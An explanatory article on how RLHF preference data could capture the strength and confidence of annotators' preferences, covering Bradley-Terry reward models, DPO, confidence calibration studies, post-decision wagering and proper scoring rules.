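# Eliciting the Strength and Confidence of Preferences in Human Feedback

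## What a choice between two answers leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Paid annotators make these comparisons, producing preference data, which is a long list of prompts, each with a winning and a losing answer.

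When an annotator chooses between two answers, the choice records which one they prefer, but not how much better it is (preference strength) or how sure they are that the choice is right or that they would make it again (confidence). Psychologists, survey researchers and economists asked people about strength and confidence long before language models existed, using rating scales, bets, rankings and sums of money, and developers have since tried several of these formats with annotators. Collecting this information is worth the effort only if the reported strength or confidence tracks something that can be checked, and if the training procedure uses the number in a way that fits its meaning.

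### How a vote becomes a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a model produces two answers to one prompt and an annotator marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better". Anthropic used eight levels in its early work on Claude models, then reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. Information about the strength of a preference can therefore be lost when the annotator's screen offers only a choice between A and B, or later, when code prepares the data.

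The pairs then go to a reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. The difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is the reward gap. To connect scores with votes, developers rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

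P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the reward gap, A's score minus B's. The loss for one comparison is −log P(winner over loser), and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible.

| Reward gap in favour of the winner | Predicted chance that the winner wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

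Only gaps count here. Adding ten points to every score changes no probability and no loss.

The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the model it started as. Lambert derives the best solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If two answers began equally likely and their scores differ by d, the odds between them become e^(d/β). With β at 1, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 3 gives about 20 to 1. The size of the gap therefore matters as well as its sign, because it determines how far training moves the model.

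Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. Since the best model's probabilities follow from the rewards, a reward can be expressed through probabilities, as β times the log of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability when training began. DPO replaces d in the Bradley-Terry loss with the difference between the two answers' rewards, written this way. Lambert notes that DPO gives every pair equal weight. Its updates are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, but this depends on the model, not on how much the annotator cared.

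### Order without distance

Ordinal data give only a ranking, like the finishing order of a race, while cardinal data also give distances, like the finishing times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. Those two choices don't show which preference is stronger.

Some uses of a reward model require only the order of the answers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the same answer on top. This holds when a system generates several answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

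When outcomes are uncertain, knowing their order from best to worst is not always enough to choose the right action. Kaufmann and colleagues compare a risky action, usually good and occasionally catastrophic, with a safe one that is always mediocre. Suppose the good outcome is worth 1 point more than the mediocre one and the catastrophe has a 10% chance. If the catastrophe is 5 points worse than mediocre, the risky action is 0.4 points better on average. If it is 20 points worse, the risky action is 1.1 points worse on average, so the safe action becomes the right choice even though the order of the three outcomes has not changed.

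Training a language model involves a similar trade across prompts, because a change that improves one answer can spoil another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation comparisons through a DPO run. Overall loss fell, yet on 27% of the prompts it rose above its starting point. They illustrate the danger with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, a gain of 100, while model B does slightly better on the other two, by 0.2 each. B wins two comparisons out of three, although A is ahead by 99.6 in total. (They also prove that no algorithm restricted to ordinal data can always select the model a developer would prefer.)

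### Size, confidence and importance

An obvious remedy is to let annotators mark some wins as bigger than others. A comparison that also records a degree, such as "slightly better" or "much better", is a graded label. Developers have found several ways to put these grades into a Bradley-Terry loss, including the margins Meta used for its Llama 2 models, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) classes these methods mainly as heuristics. But whichever loss developers choose, the grade itself is ambiguous, because an annotator who ticks "much better" may mean that the difference in quality is large, that they are certain which answer is better, or that a good answer matters a lot for this prompt.

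Whitfill and Slocum use two comparisons to show how these meanings differ. In one, the answers are identical except that the loser contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, the winner gives accurate health information and the loser gives dangerously wrong medical advice. In both, the winner would get nearly 100% of votes, and annotators could be fully confident in their choice. But fixing the spelling is a small improvement that few readers would care about, while correcting the medical advice is a large improvement to an answer that somebody may act on.

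Other combinations are easy to construct. Two treatment plans for a rare illness may have very different consequences, while an annotator without medical training can do little better than guess which is preferable. Someone may also love one poem, dislike another, and be certain of choosing the same way next week, even though the request has no consequences for anyone.

Size and importance are harder to separate from each other than from confidence. Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer's preferences between models determine the reward function, except that one can add a different constant to the scores on each prompt and multiply all scores by the same positive number. Multiplying the scores on medical prompts alone would change which model is best. Reward gaps can therefore guide trade-offs between prompts only if they reflect each prompt's importance. If an annotator grades an answer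 "much better" relative to what is normal for that kind of question, the size of that preference can't be compared across kinds of question.

### Why vote frequency stands in for size

The Bradley-Terry formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a reward gap from a vote. If a share p of judges prefers A, the implied gap is log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 0.9 for a 71% majority, 2.9 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%. A method without any data on strength can therefore produce gaps of different sizes, but it gives the spelling error and the medical error equally large gaps because both had the same near-unanimous vote.

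Inferring the size of a reward gap from how often annotators prefer one answer requires an assumption about noise, which Sun and colleagues spell out. They assume that each answer has a fixed true value and that each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers is drawn at random from a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that is the same for all prompts and answers. The reward gap is measured in units of this curve's spread, so if the spread varies from pair to pair, the gaps are not comparable. An answer whose true value is higher by 1 wins 73% of votes when the noise has its standard spread. It wins 98% when the spread is a quarter as large because everyone can see the other answer's flaw, and 58% when the spread is three times as large.

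Psychologists met this problem a century ago in scales for grading handwriting and drawings. The makers of these scales assumed that two differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. In 1927, Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* used a constructed example to show that this assumption can be wrong. It has three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, each better and more ambiguous than the last. The spread of judges' impressions grows by a factor of 1.5 from A to B and again from B to C. B is better than A by an amount equal to A's spread, and C is better than B by an amount equal to B's spread. The step from B to C is therefore 1.5 times as large as the step from A to B, yet judges pick the better specimen 71% of the time in both pairs. Bradley-Terry would assign both steps the same gap of 0.9.

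Thurstone accepted the assumption for lifted weights, where the cylinders all look alike, but he thought it unlikely to hold for English compositions. A language model's answers are much more like compositions than weights.

The noise in preference votes can also come from different sources. Thurstone's companion paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the observation that one person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator is perfectly consistent, and the variation comes from which annotator gets the task. They point out that either starting point can lead to the same formula. Yet a 50–50 vote may mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the annotators firmly want a short answer and the other half firmly want a long one. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) notes that an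 even split implies a reward gap of zero under Bradley-Terry, so the model treats both cases the same. Standard training cannot distinguish them either, because it pools all votes and drops the record of who cast them. *PEBS* (2026) criticises this practice for producing a reward model that fits an average annotator rather than any actual one.

### One vote per pair

All of this requires knowing how often people choose one answer over the other. Whitfill and Slocum observe that real preference datasets typically contain only one comparison for any two answers. One comparison can only give a frequency of 100% or 0%.

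The Bradley-Terry model came from settings with far more comparisons per item than reward modeling has. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of competing models. Visitors there cast more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas each answer in a typical reward model training set takes part in one.

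If ten annotators split seven to three on a pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(7/3), about 0.85. With only one vote, the loss has no lowest point. It keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.002 at 6, and as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, nothing in the vote stops the gap from growing towards infinity. One fix is identity preference optimization, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents as a response to DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences look certain. It penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target of 1. This stops the gap from growing without limit, but the target is the same for every pair, so the method again treats the spelling error and the medical error alike.

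In practice, reward models do learn something about how far apart two answers are, even from one vote per pair. A neural network gives similar scores to similar answers, so votes on many related pairs can partly replace repeated votes on one. In simulations with known true values, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the score gaps of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model correlated with the true differences well above chance. This supports the point, but the simulated votes came from choice models in which larger differences produce more lopsided or faster choices, and people may not follow that pattern in the spelling case. The data also can't show that a gap of 2 between poems equals a gap of 2 between programs if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code.

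With a fixed labeling budget, collecting more votes per pair means covering fewer pairs. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes two ways to use 50,000 labels: 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, or 50,000 prompts with one. The labels in that experiment came from another language model, because most existing datasets had too few annotators per pair to estimate a probability. Even ten votes per pair give little information about how strong a very strong preference is. A response that wins 95% of the time in the long run gets all ten votes in 60% of samples, and one that wins 99% of the time does so in 90%. Ten votes will therefore often fail to distinguish the two cases, even though the implied gaps, 2.9 and 4.6 in log-odds, are far apart.

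### What a strength label could be checked against

Asking annotators directly for a degree avoids the single-vote problem, provided the answers are meaningful. The general test is calibration, the agreement between a reported degree and an observed frequency or magnitude. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the exact definition for a reward model's probabilities. Among all pairs where the model predicts that the first answer wins with probability p, the first answer should win in a share p of cases. Likewise, if annotators say they are 80% sure on each of a thousand comparisons, about 800 of their choices should turn out right. Expected calibration error, a common summary, sorts the predictions into bins, takes the difference between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin, and averages those differences, giving more weight to bins that hold more predictions.

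The natural checks on an annotator's confidence are their own repeated votes and the votes of others. Psychological evidence suggests that people's sense of certainty follows both. Koriat and Adiv (2011) propose that a person forms an attitude judgment by drawing a small sample of considerations, and that their certainty reflects how likely a new sample would be to lead to the same judgment. Consistent with this, people took longer and were less confident when their judgment differed from their own usual answer or from the answer most people gave. Agreement with others is a weaker check where tastes legitimately differ, since an annotator in the minority may be right about what they themselves prefer.

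Neither repeatability nor agreement measures the size of a preference. Annotators would all make the same choice about spelling every time, even if they cared little about it. Measuring size and importance requires looking at what people do when something is at stake. Koriat and Adiv note that research on attitude strength rests on the assumption that strong attitudes translate into action more than weak ones. In a chat system, that action might be repeating the question or closing the tab, two of the signals that Lambert mentions. But a user may close the tab because the answer was useless or because it was all they needed.

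The most direct check so far is to have annotators choose between whole models. Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. The same annotators had also compared the individual answers, both by picking the better one and by stating how much money the improvement was worth to them. Training on the money values selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO trained on the picks alone. This supports the view that the stated amounts carry information about trade-offs that the picks lack. However, because the amounts and the final choices came from the same people, the check tests whether annotators are consistent with themselves. It would also be hard to extend to realistic systems, since Whitfill and Slocum estimate that an annotator might need weeks to decide between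 two commercial chatbots.

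## Confidence ratings in perception experiments

In a typical perception experiment, a person decides which of two weights is heavier, or which way a cloud of dots is drifting, and then reports how sure they are. The experimenter knows the correct answer and can therefore check the confidence ratings by counting how often each level goes with a correct choice. Annotators' comparisons have no such answer to check against, so these experiments show how well people use a confidence scale under more favourable conditions than annotation offers.

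### Weights on a fingertip

*On Small Differences in Sensation* (Peirce and Jastrow, 1885) tested the then-common claim that people cannot tell two sensations apart at all when the difference falls below some threshold. Peirce and Jastrow took turns as the subject. A converted post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip with a steady weight. An operator behind a screen either added a small weight and then removed it, or removed it and then put it back. Shuffled playing cards determined the order. The small weight was 15, 30 or 60 grams, against a kilogram on the scale.

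The subject said which of the two sequences he had felt and graded his confidence from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no preference for either answer, a 1 meant a distinct leaning, a 2 meant "some little confidence of being right", and a 3 meant as much confidence as anyone would have about such sensations. Peirce and Jastrow counted the errors at each grade. The log odds below are calculated from those counts as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers.

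| Grade | Peirce: trials | Right | Log odds | Jastrow: trials | Right | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 706 | 62% | 0.5 | 1,123 | 70% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 282 | 82% | 1.5 | 594 | 84% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 102 | 90% | 2.2 | 196 | 94% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 35 | 97% | 3.5 | 62 | 97% | 3.4 |

For both men, each step up the confidence scale raised the log odds of a correct answer by about one, although the bottom row rests on only three errors. Both were also right well over half the time when they felt they were guessing. This was evidence against a perceptual threshold, and it suggests that an annotator's vote can be worth keeping even when they report no preference.

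Peirce and Jastrow summarised the pattern as m = c log(p / (1 − p)), where m is the average grade for a given weight difference, p is the chance of a right answer at that difference, and c is a constant for the person. Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, call this the first attempt to describe confidence with an equation. The reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is the same log odds, with p as the winner's share of the votes. If an annotator's grades followed the formula with c equal to 1, pairs with 88% of votes going one way would get an average grade of 2, and a developer could use that grade directly as a reward gap. But the grade, like the gap, would be as high when one response has an obvious spelling error as when one gives dangerous medical advice.

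Jastrow's grades also drifted. By the time he moved on to differences of 5, 10 and 20 grams, practice had sharpened his judgment, but his confidence fell sharply. In 1,675 trials he never gave a 2 or a 3, and 93% of his grades were 0. Peirce and Jastrow thought this was because he no longer had the feeling of a 60-gram difference fresh in his memory. An annotator who moves from a batch of very unequal answers to a batch of close ones may shift in the same way, which would make their grades from different weeks hard to compare.

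### Boundaries on an internal signal

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, gives a simple account of where a confidence grade comes from. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) sets it out for tasks with two possible answers. Each stimulus produces an internal signal in the observer, which the theory treats as a number. The number varies from one occasion to the next even when the stimulus stays the same, much as Thurstone assumed for repeated judgments of one pair. The numbers for each of the two types of stimulus follow a bell curve, with one curve centred higher than the other. The distance between the centres, in units of the curves' spread, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the observer can tell the two types apart.

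The observer places a boundary midway between the centres and gives one answer for signals above it and the other for signals below it. When d′ is 2, the centres lie at −1 and +1, and the observer is right 84% of the time.

Confidence requires only some additional boundaries. An observer with two grades might report high confidence whenever the signal is above 1 or below −1, and low confidence in between. Four grades, as in the pressure experiments, take three additional boundaries on each side. (Ordinal regression applies the same idea to reward models, estimating from the data where annotators place their boundaries.)

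The model also explains why log odds appear in the pressure data. At a signal x, the ratio of the two bell curves' heights is e^(−(x−1)²/2) / e^(−(x+1)²/2), which simplifies to e^(2x). The log odds in favour of the higher centre are therefore 2x, or d′ times x in general. A signal of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of being right, and a signal of 1.5 gives 95%. If the boundaries are evenly spaced, the grades rise roughly linearly with the log odds.

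A reward gap, however, is a property of a pair of answers, whereas an internal signal can differ each time someone judges that pair. Even when a pair splits annotators evenly, a few will get a strong signal by chance and report high confidence. Averaging several annotators' confidence ratings, counted as positive for A and negative for B, would cancel much of this noise, but most preference datasets have only one vote per pair.

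### Bias and sensitivity

Two people with the same accuracy can use the grades very differently. For example, three observers, Ann, Ben and Cara, might all have a d′ of 2 and be right 84% of the time. Ann gives a high grade when her signal is more than 1 away from the decision boundary, and Ben does so only when his is more than 1.5 away. Extra noise affects Cara's grades but not her choices, so her grades are only as informative as those of a perfect grader with a d′ of 1.

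| | Right answers with a high grade | Wrong answers with a high grade | Accuracy when the grade is high | Accuracy when the grade is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 59% | 14% | 96% | 72% |
| Ben | 37% | 4% | 98% | 78% |
| Cara | 45% | 22% | 92% | 79% |

Ben differs from Ann only in bias, the general readiness to give high grades. Cara has lower sensitivity, which is how well the grades separate right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy mixes bias with sensitivity.

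Researchers separate them with the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, where "type 2" refers to judgments about one's own judgments. The curve plots the share of right answers that get a high grade against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible cut-off between high and low. Ann's and Ben's results are different points on the same curve, because Ann could reproduce Ben's numbers by moving her cut-off. Cara's result is below that curve. If Ann relaxed her cut-off until 22% of her wrong answers got a high grade, 68% of her right answers would also get one, compared with 45% for Cara.

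On a scale with several grades, each grade can serve as a cut-off. Of Peirce's right answers, 45% had a grade of 1 or higher, 16% had a 2 or higher, and 4% had a 3. For his wrong answers, the figures were 19%, 3% and 0.3%. Plotting the right-answer percentage against the wrong-answer percentage at each cut-off, and joining the points with straight lines, gives an area under the curve of 0.64. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher grade than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random grades would give 0.5. Jastrow's area is 0.63, so the two men's grades were about equally informative. Both areas are partly due to the mixture of small and large weights, since an easy trial tends to produce both a right answer and a high grade.

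The area also tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the person's grading is no more skilful. To deal with this, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed a measure called meta-d′ in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect grader would need to produce the person's type 2 curve. Ann and Ben have a meta-d′ of 2, equal to their d′, while Cara has a meta-d′ of 1. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a ratio of 1 for Ann and Ben and 0.5 for Cara, so Cara loses half the evidence behind her choices when she grades them.

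In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested meta-d′, the ratio meta-d′/d′ and 15 other measures on six large datasets. All 17 fell, as a valid measure should, when he altered a few percent of the confidence ratings by lowering them on right answers and raising them on wrong ones. Meta-d′ rose strongly when the task became easier, but dividing it by d′ removed most of that effect.

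Reliability was the larger problem. In one dataset, 70 people completed 500 trials on each of six days. The day-to-day reliability of people's average confidence was above 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The reliability of the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ reached only 0.42, even when Rahnev used 400 trials a day to estimate it. An annotation company could therefore quickly identify annotators who tend to give high grades, and correct for it. Finding out whose high grades deserve more trust would take hundreds of judgments per person, all with known right answers, and the result might not hold on another day. Low reliability can also arise because people differ little in the ability the ratio measures, in which case ranking annotators by it would achieve little.

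### Hard items and easy items

A confidence grade of 4 means little outside the experiment that defined it, but researchers can check the calibration of stated probabilities such as "70% sure". Fleming and Lau report that people who state probabilities are typically overconfident, with an average stated probability higher than the share of answers they get right.

The size and even the direction of the error can depend on difficulty. Peirce and Jastrow noticed that the same confidence grade was more likely to be right when the weight difference was larger, and fixed boundaries between grades are enough to produce this effect. Suppose an observer says "90% sure" when the signal is more than 1 from the decision boundary and "65% sure" otherwise. Her "90% sure" answers are right 96% of the time on easy items, with a d′ of 2, but 82% of the time on hard items, with a d′ of 1. Across all her answers,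 her average confidence on the easy items is 78% and her accuracy is 84%. On the hard items, her average confidence is 74% and her accuracy is 69%. Psychologists call this pattern of underconfidence on easy items and overconfidence on hard ones the hard–easy effect.

Annotators face a similar mixture when they compare cooking tips and physics derivations on the same day. A developer might convert "90% sure" into a soft label, a target probability of 0.90 instead of 1. If the annotator behaved like this observer, that target would be too low for the cooking tips and too high for the physics.

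Confidence ratings can be informative even when they are badly calibrated. Fleming and Lau describe a person who gets 60% of general knowledge questions right, and who reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, far above her accuracy, but anyone who knew her habit could perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Learning such a habit requires a set of questions with known answers, which is harder to assemble for poems than for trivia.

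### Choosing between snacks

A choice between two chocolate bars has no objectively right answer, so De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence in value-based choice*, compared each person's choices with their own valuations. Twenty volunteers, who had fasted for four hours, chose between pairs of snacks from a set of 19 while in a brain scanner. Each pair appeared twice with the sides swapped, for a total of 340 choices. After each choice, the volunteers moved a slider between 1 and 6 to rate their confidence that they had made the right choice for themselves.

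Afterwards the volunteers bid between £0 and £3 for every snack, in an auction whose rules made it best to bid the most they would pay. One choice then counted for real, and for another hour each volunteer could eat only what they had bought. De Martino and colleagues treated a choice as accurate if the volunteer had picked the snack they later bid more for.

When the volunteers felt surer, their choices followed their bids more closely, so confidence rose with accuracy in this sense. For 19 of the 20 volunteers, a model that included confidence predicted choices better than one based on the bids alone.

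Confidence was much less closely tied to preference strength. On average, the difference between the two bids explained only 17.7% of the variance in a person's confidence ratings. Some of the rest must come from imprecision in the sliders and bids. But when a pair was repeated, nearly all the volunteers gave more consistent confidence ratings than the bid difference could explain. Either their confidence depended on something besides value, such as how easy two snacks are to compare, or the bids didn't fully measure what the snacks were worth to them.

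De Martino and colleagues explain the loose connection with a race model. Evidence for each snack accumulates until one total reaches a threshold, and confidence is the gap between the two totals at that point. Because the evidence fluctuates, the same pair can produce a large gap on one occasion and a small one on the next. The model is better at explaining why confidence varies between occasions than why certain pairs consistently get unusually high or low confidence.

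Confidence also predicted changes of mind in the second round, when the volunteers reversed 14.7% of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 500, their initial confidence averaged 211 for choices they later reversed and 340 for choices they repeated, and it predicted reversals even after allowing for the difference in bids. Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, also found that people were more likely to change their minds after a low-confidence choice. The effect was strongest in those whose confidence reports were more faithful.

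These results support treating an annotator's confidence as a forecast of whether they would make the same choice again, but give much weaker support for treating it as a measure of how much better the chosen option is. All the snacks were cheap, so the study can't show whether confidence would follow value more closely if some differences were very large. De Martino and colleagues also excluded eight of their 28 recruits, including three for erratic choices and one for using too little of the confidence scale. A pool of annotators will contain similar people.

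### Asking which judgment is surer

Researchers can also measure confidence without a rating scale or a bet. In confidence forced choice, a person makes two judgments and then says which is more likely to be right. According to Mamassian (2020), in *Confidence Forced-Choice and Other Metaperceptual Tasks*, this isolates sensitivity from bias. Even someone who feels sure of everything has to pick one of the two judgments. Ann and Ben, who differ only in where they place the boundary for a high grade, would do equally well, while Cara would pick the wrong judgment more often. *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, in which participants looked for a small target in two successive displays, adds that the method spares people from having to translate a feeling into an arbitrary number.

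People can do this task. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* reports that participants discriminated more finely on the judgments they picked as surer than on those they passed over. Earlier, in *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009) let observers choose which of two noisy images to work with. They could reliably tell how uncertain each image was, and could improve their performance by choosing the less uncertain one.

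Forced choice does not remove every kind of bias. *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments* compared two kinds of moving-dot display, one with a slight average tilt and dots moving in similar directions, the other with a larger tilt and more scattered directions. Participants were equally accurate on both, but many consistently felt surer about one kind. The kind they favoured varied from person to person and was the same a week later. Similarly, an annotator might feel surer about essays than about code without judging essays any better, and forced choice would make this look like a difference in reliability.

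The method also gives only the order of confidence. A person has to pick one judgment as the surer of two, whether both are near-guesses or both are near-certainties. With enough such choices, a developer could rank an annotator's comparisons from most to least sure. The developer would still need something such as repeated votes on some of the pairs to attach a probability to any place in that ranking.

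## Betting on one's own judgement

Annotators have nothing at stake when they rate their confidence. An annotator who ticks "very sure" on every comparison finishes sooner than one who thinks about each, and one who suspects the company likes decisive workers may tick it even when in doubt. Even a careful annotator may not know what "8 out of 10" means. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives poor motivation and miscommunication as reasons to replace ratings with bets. An annotator with money at stake has a reason to think about each comparison, and only needs to understand how to place a bet.

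### Making honesty pay

Paying annotators encourages honest reports only if honesty earns them the most on average. Suppose a company pays one cent for each percentage point of stated confidence when an annotator is right, and one cent for each point by which that confidence falls short of 100 when they are wrong. An annotator who is 70% sure would earn an average of 58 cents by saying so, but 70 cents by claiming to be certain.

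A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which people maximize their expected payment by reporting their true probability. A common example is the quadratic rule, which dates from the 1950s. If q is the reported probability of being right, the rule pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars for a right answer and 1 − q² dollars for a wrong one. The table shows these payments in cents, with the average payment for someone who is really 70% sure in the last column.

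| Report | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Average at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 60% | 84 | 64 | 78 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 80% | 96 | 36 | 78 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 |

If an annotator's true belief is p and they report q, their average payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The report affects only the last term, a penalty that is zero when q equals p. The middle term rewards effort, because it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. If reading both answers properly raises an annotator's confidence from 70% to a justified 90%, their average payment rises from 79 cents to 91.

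The formula also has a weakness, because a report that is 10 points off costs only one cent. A report of 50% guarantees 75 cents, and someone who dislikes risk may give up the extra four cents for that certainty.

### Small and large stakes

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey used a simpler bet to look for knowledge that people don't realise they have. Participants made a decision, then staked a small or large sum on it, winning the stake if they were right and losing it if they were wrong. Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* describes the results. A patient known as G.Y., whose brain damage left him able to detect things he denied seeing, was right about a faint pattern in 70% of trials but bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. Other participants memorised strings of letters, learned afterwards that the strings followed hidden rules, and judged whether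 new strings obeyed them. They were right 81% of the time but bet high after only 45% of their right answers, compared with 32% of their wrong ones.

The team also had people draw cards from four decks, two of which made money in the long run. Players came to favour the good decks, but usually turned over at least 30 cards from them before they bet aggressively. This delay disappeared when the experimenters asked players about the decks every tenth draw, so asking people about their knowledge seems to have changed what they knew.

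The percentages for the letter task imply that people were right 86% of the time after a high bet and 78% after a low one. They could bet £1 or £2 and won about 92p per string, but would have won £1.24 by betting £2 every time. Persaud and colleagues took such missed earnings as a sign that participants did not know they were right.

That inference depends on what a low bet means. Someone who is right with probability p and stakes s wins (2p − 1)s on average. This grows with the stake whenever p is above 50%, so a person who cares only about average winnings should bet high whether they are 55% or 95% sure. A two-level bet can therefore reveal degrees of confidence only if people do not maximise their average winnings.

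One reason bets can fail to reflect confidence is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing a sum more than one enjoys gaining it. If losses count double, raising the stake from £1 to £2 is worthwhile only for someone more than 67% sure of being right. Persaud credits this objection to Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher, and suggests comparing the same person's bets under different conditions. G.Y. bet high when he consciously saw the pattern, so he wasn't refusing to gamble in general. But a loss-averse person also bets high when nearly certain, so this comparison doesn't rule out loss aversion.

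Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared bets with verbal reports by giving the letter task to 70 students. Forty staked one or two sweets on each answer, and 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Bettors staked one sweet 63% of the time, while the other students said they were guessing 46% of the time. The bets were no better than the verbal reports at separating right answers from wrong ones. To measure risk aversion, Dienes and Seth asked most of the students what they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of £10 or £100. More risk-averse bettors placed less informative bets (a correlation of 0.52), but verbal reports showed no such link with risk aversion.

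Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, varied the stake. Thirteen people judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum of £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. As the larger sum rose, people chose it less often after correct answers, although their accuracy stayed the same. In the best-fitting model, they weighted losses 2.7 times as heavily as gains on average. The stakes mostly moved the boundary for betting high, just as Ben's boundary for a high grade was further out than Ann's. For the hardest strings, the bets also became less informative, and their sensitivity fell from 0.91 in the £1 blocks to 0.50 in the £10 blocks.

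Recent luck can affect bets too. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, people bet more after a losing streak, but their confidence ratings were generally higher after wins. An annotator who could see their running total might also bet more after losses, and a developer would misread the larger bets as clearer preferences.

Dienes and Seth used a bet with no losses. Thirty students judged a string and then picked one of two shuffled cards, only one of which was worth a sweet. They could stake their chance of a sweet on the judgement or on the card. Their judgements were right 75% of the time when they bet on them and 58% when they bet on the card, a difference about as large as the one for verbal reports. Risk aversion had no detectable effect on the bets, although a sample of 30 could easily miss a moderate effect.

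### Playing for a prize

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui dealt with dislike of risk in another way. They kept the quadratic formula but paid in chances of winning a fixed prize. The numbers in the table above then become percentages, so a report of 70% gives a 91% chance of the prize if the answer is right and a 51% chance if it is wrong. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

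Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their beliefs honestly when a prize is at stake. They told undergraduates the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 3 in 10, and asked them to report that chance for an opportunity to win $8. To answer honestly, participants only had to copy the number. All were told that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they were told about the payment.

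| What participants learned about the payment | False reports | When the chance was 50% | When it was 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| A short description of the rule, without numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| The chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |

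Seeing the exact incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Most of the additional false reports were shifted towards 50%, and some participants explained that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. The calculator, which showed that honesty maximised the overall chance of winning, eliminated this shift, but many reports were still false. Another group started with no numerical information about the incentives and saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

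To test whether the task's wording was the cause, Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the lotteries without asking them to state a belief. Most did not choose the lottery with the best overall chance. When the red urn had a 20% chance, half picked a lottery closer to the safe middle.

Danz and colleagues found the same effect in a less artificial task than copying a number, in which people judged their own performance in an arithmetic contest. When participants weren't shown the exact incentives, men rated their chance of finishing first in a four-person group 15 percentage points higher than women with similar scores did. When the incentives were shown, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

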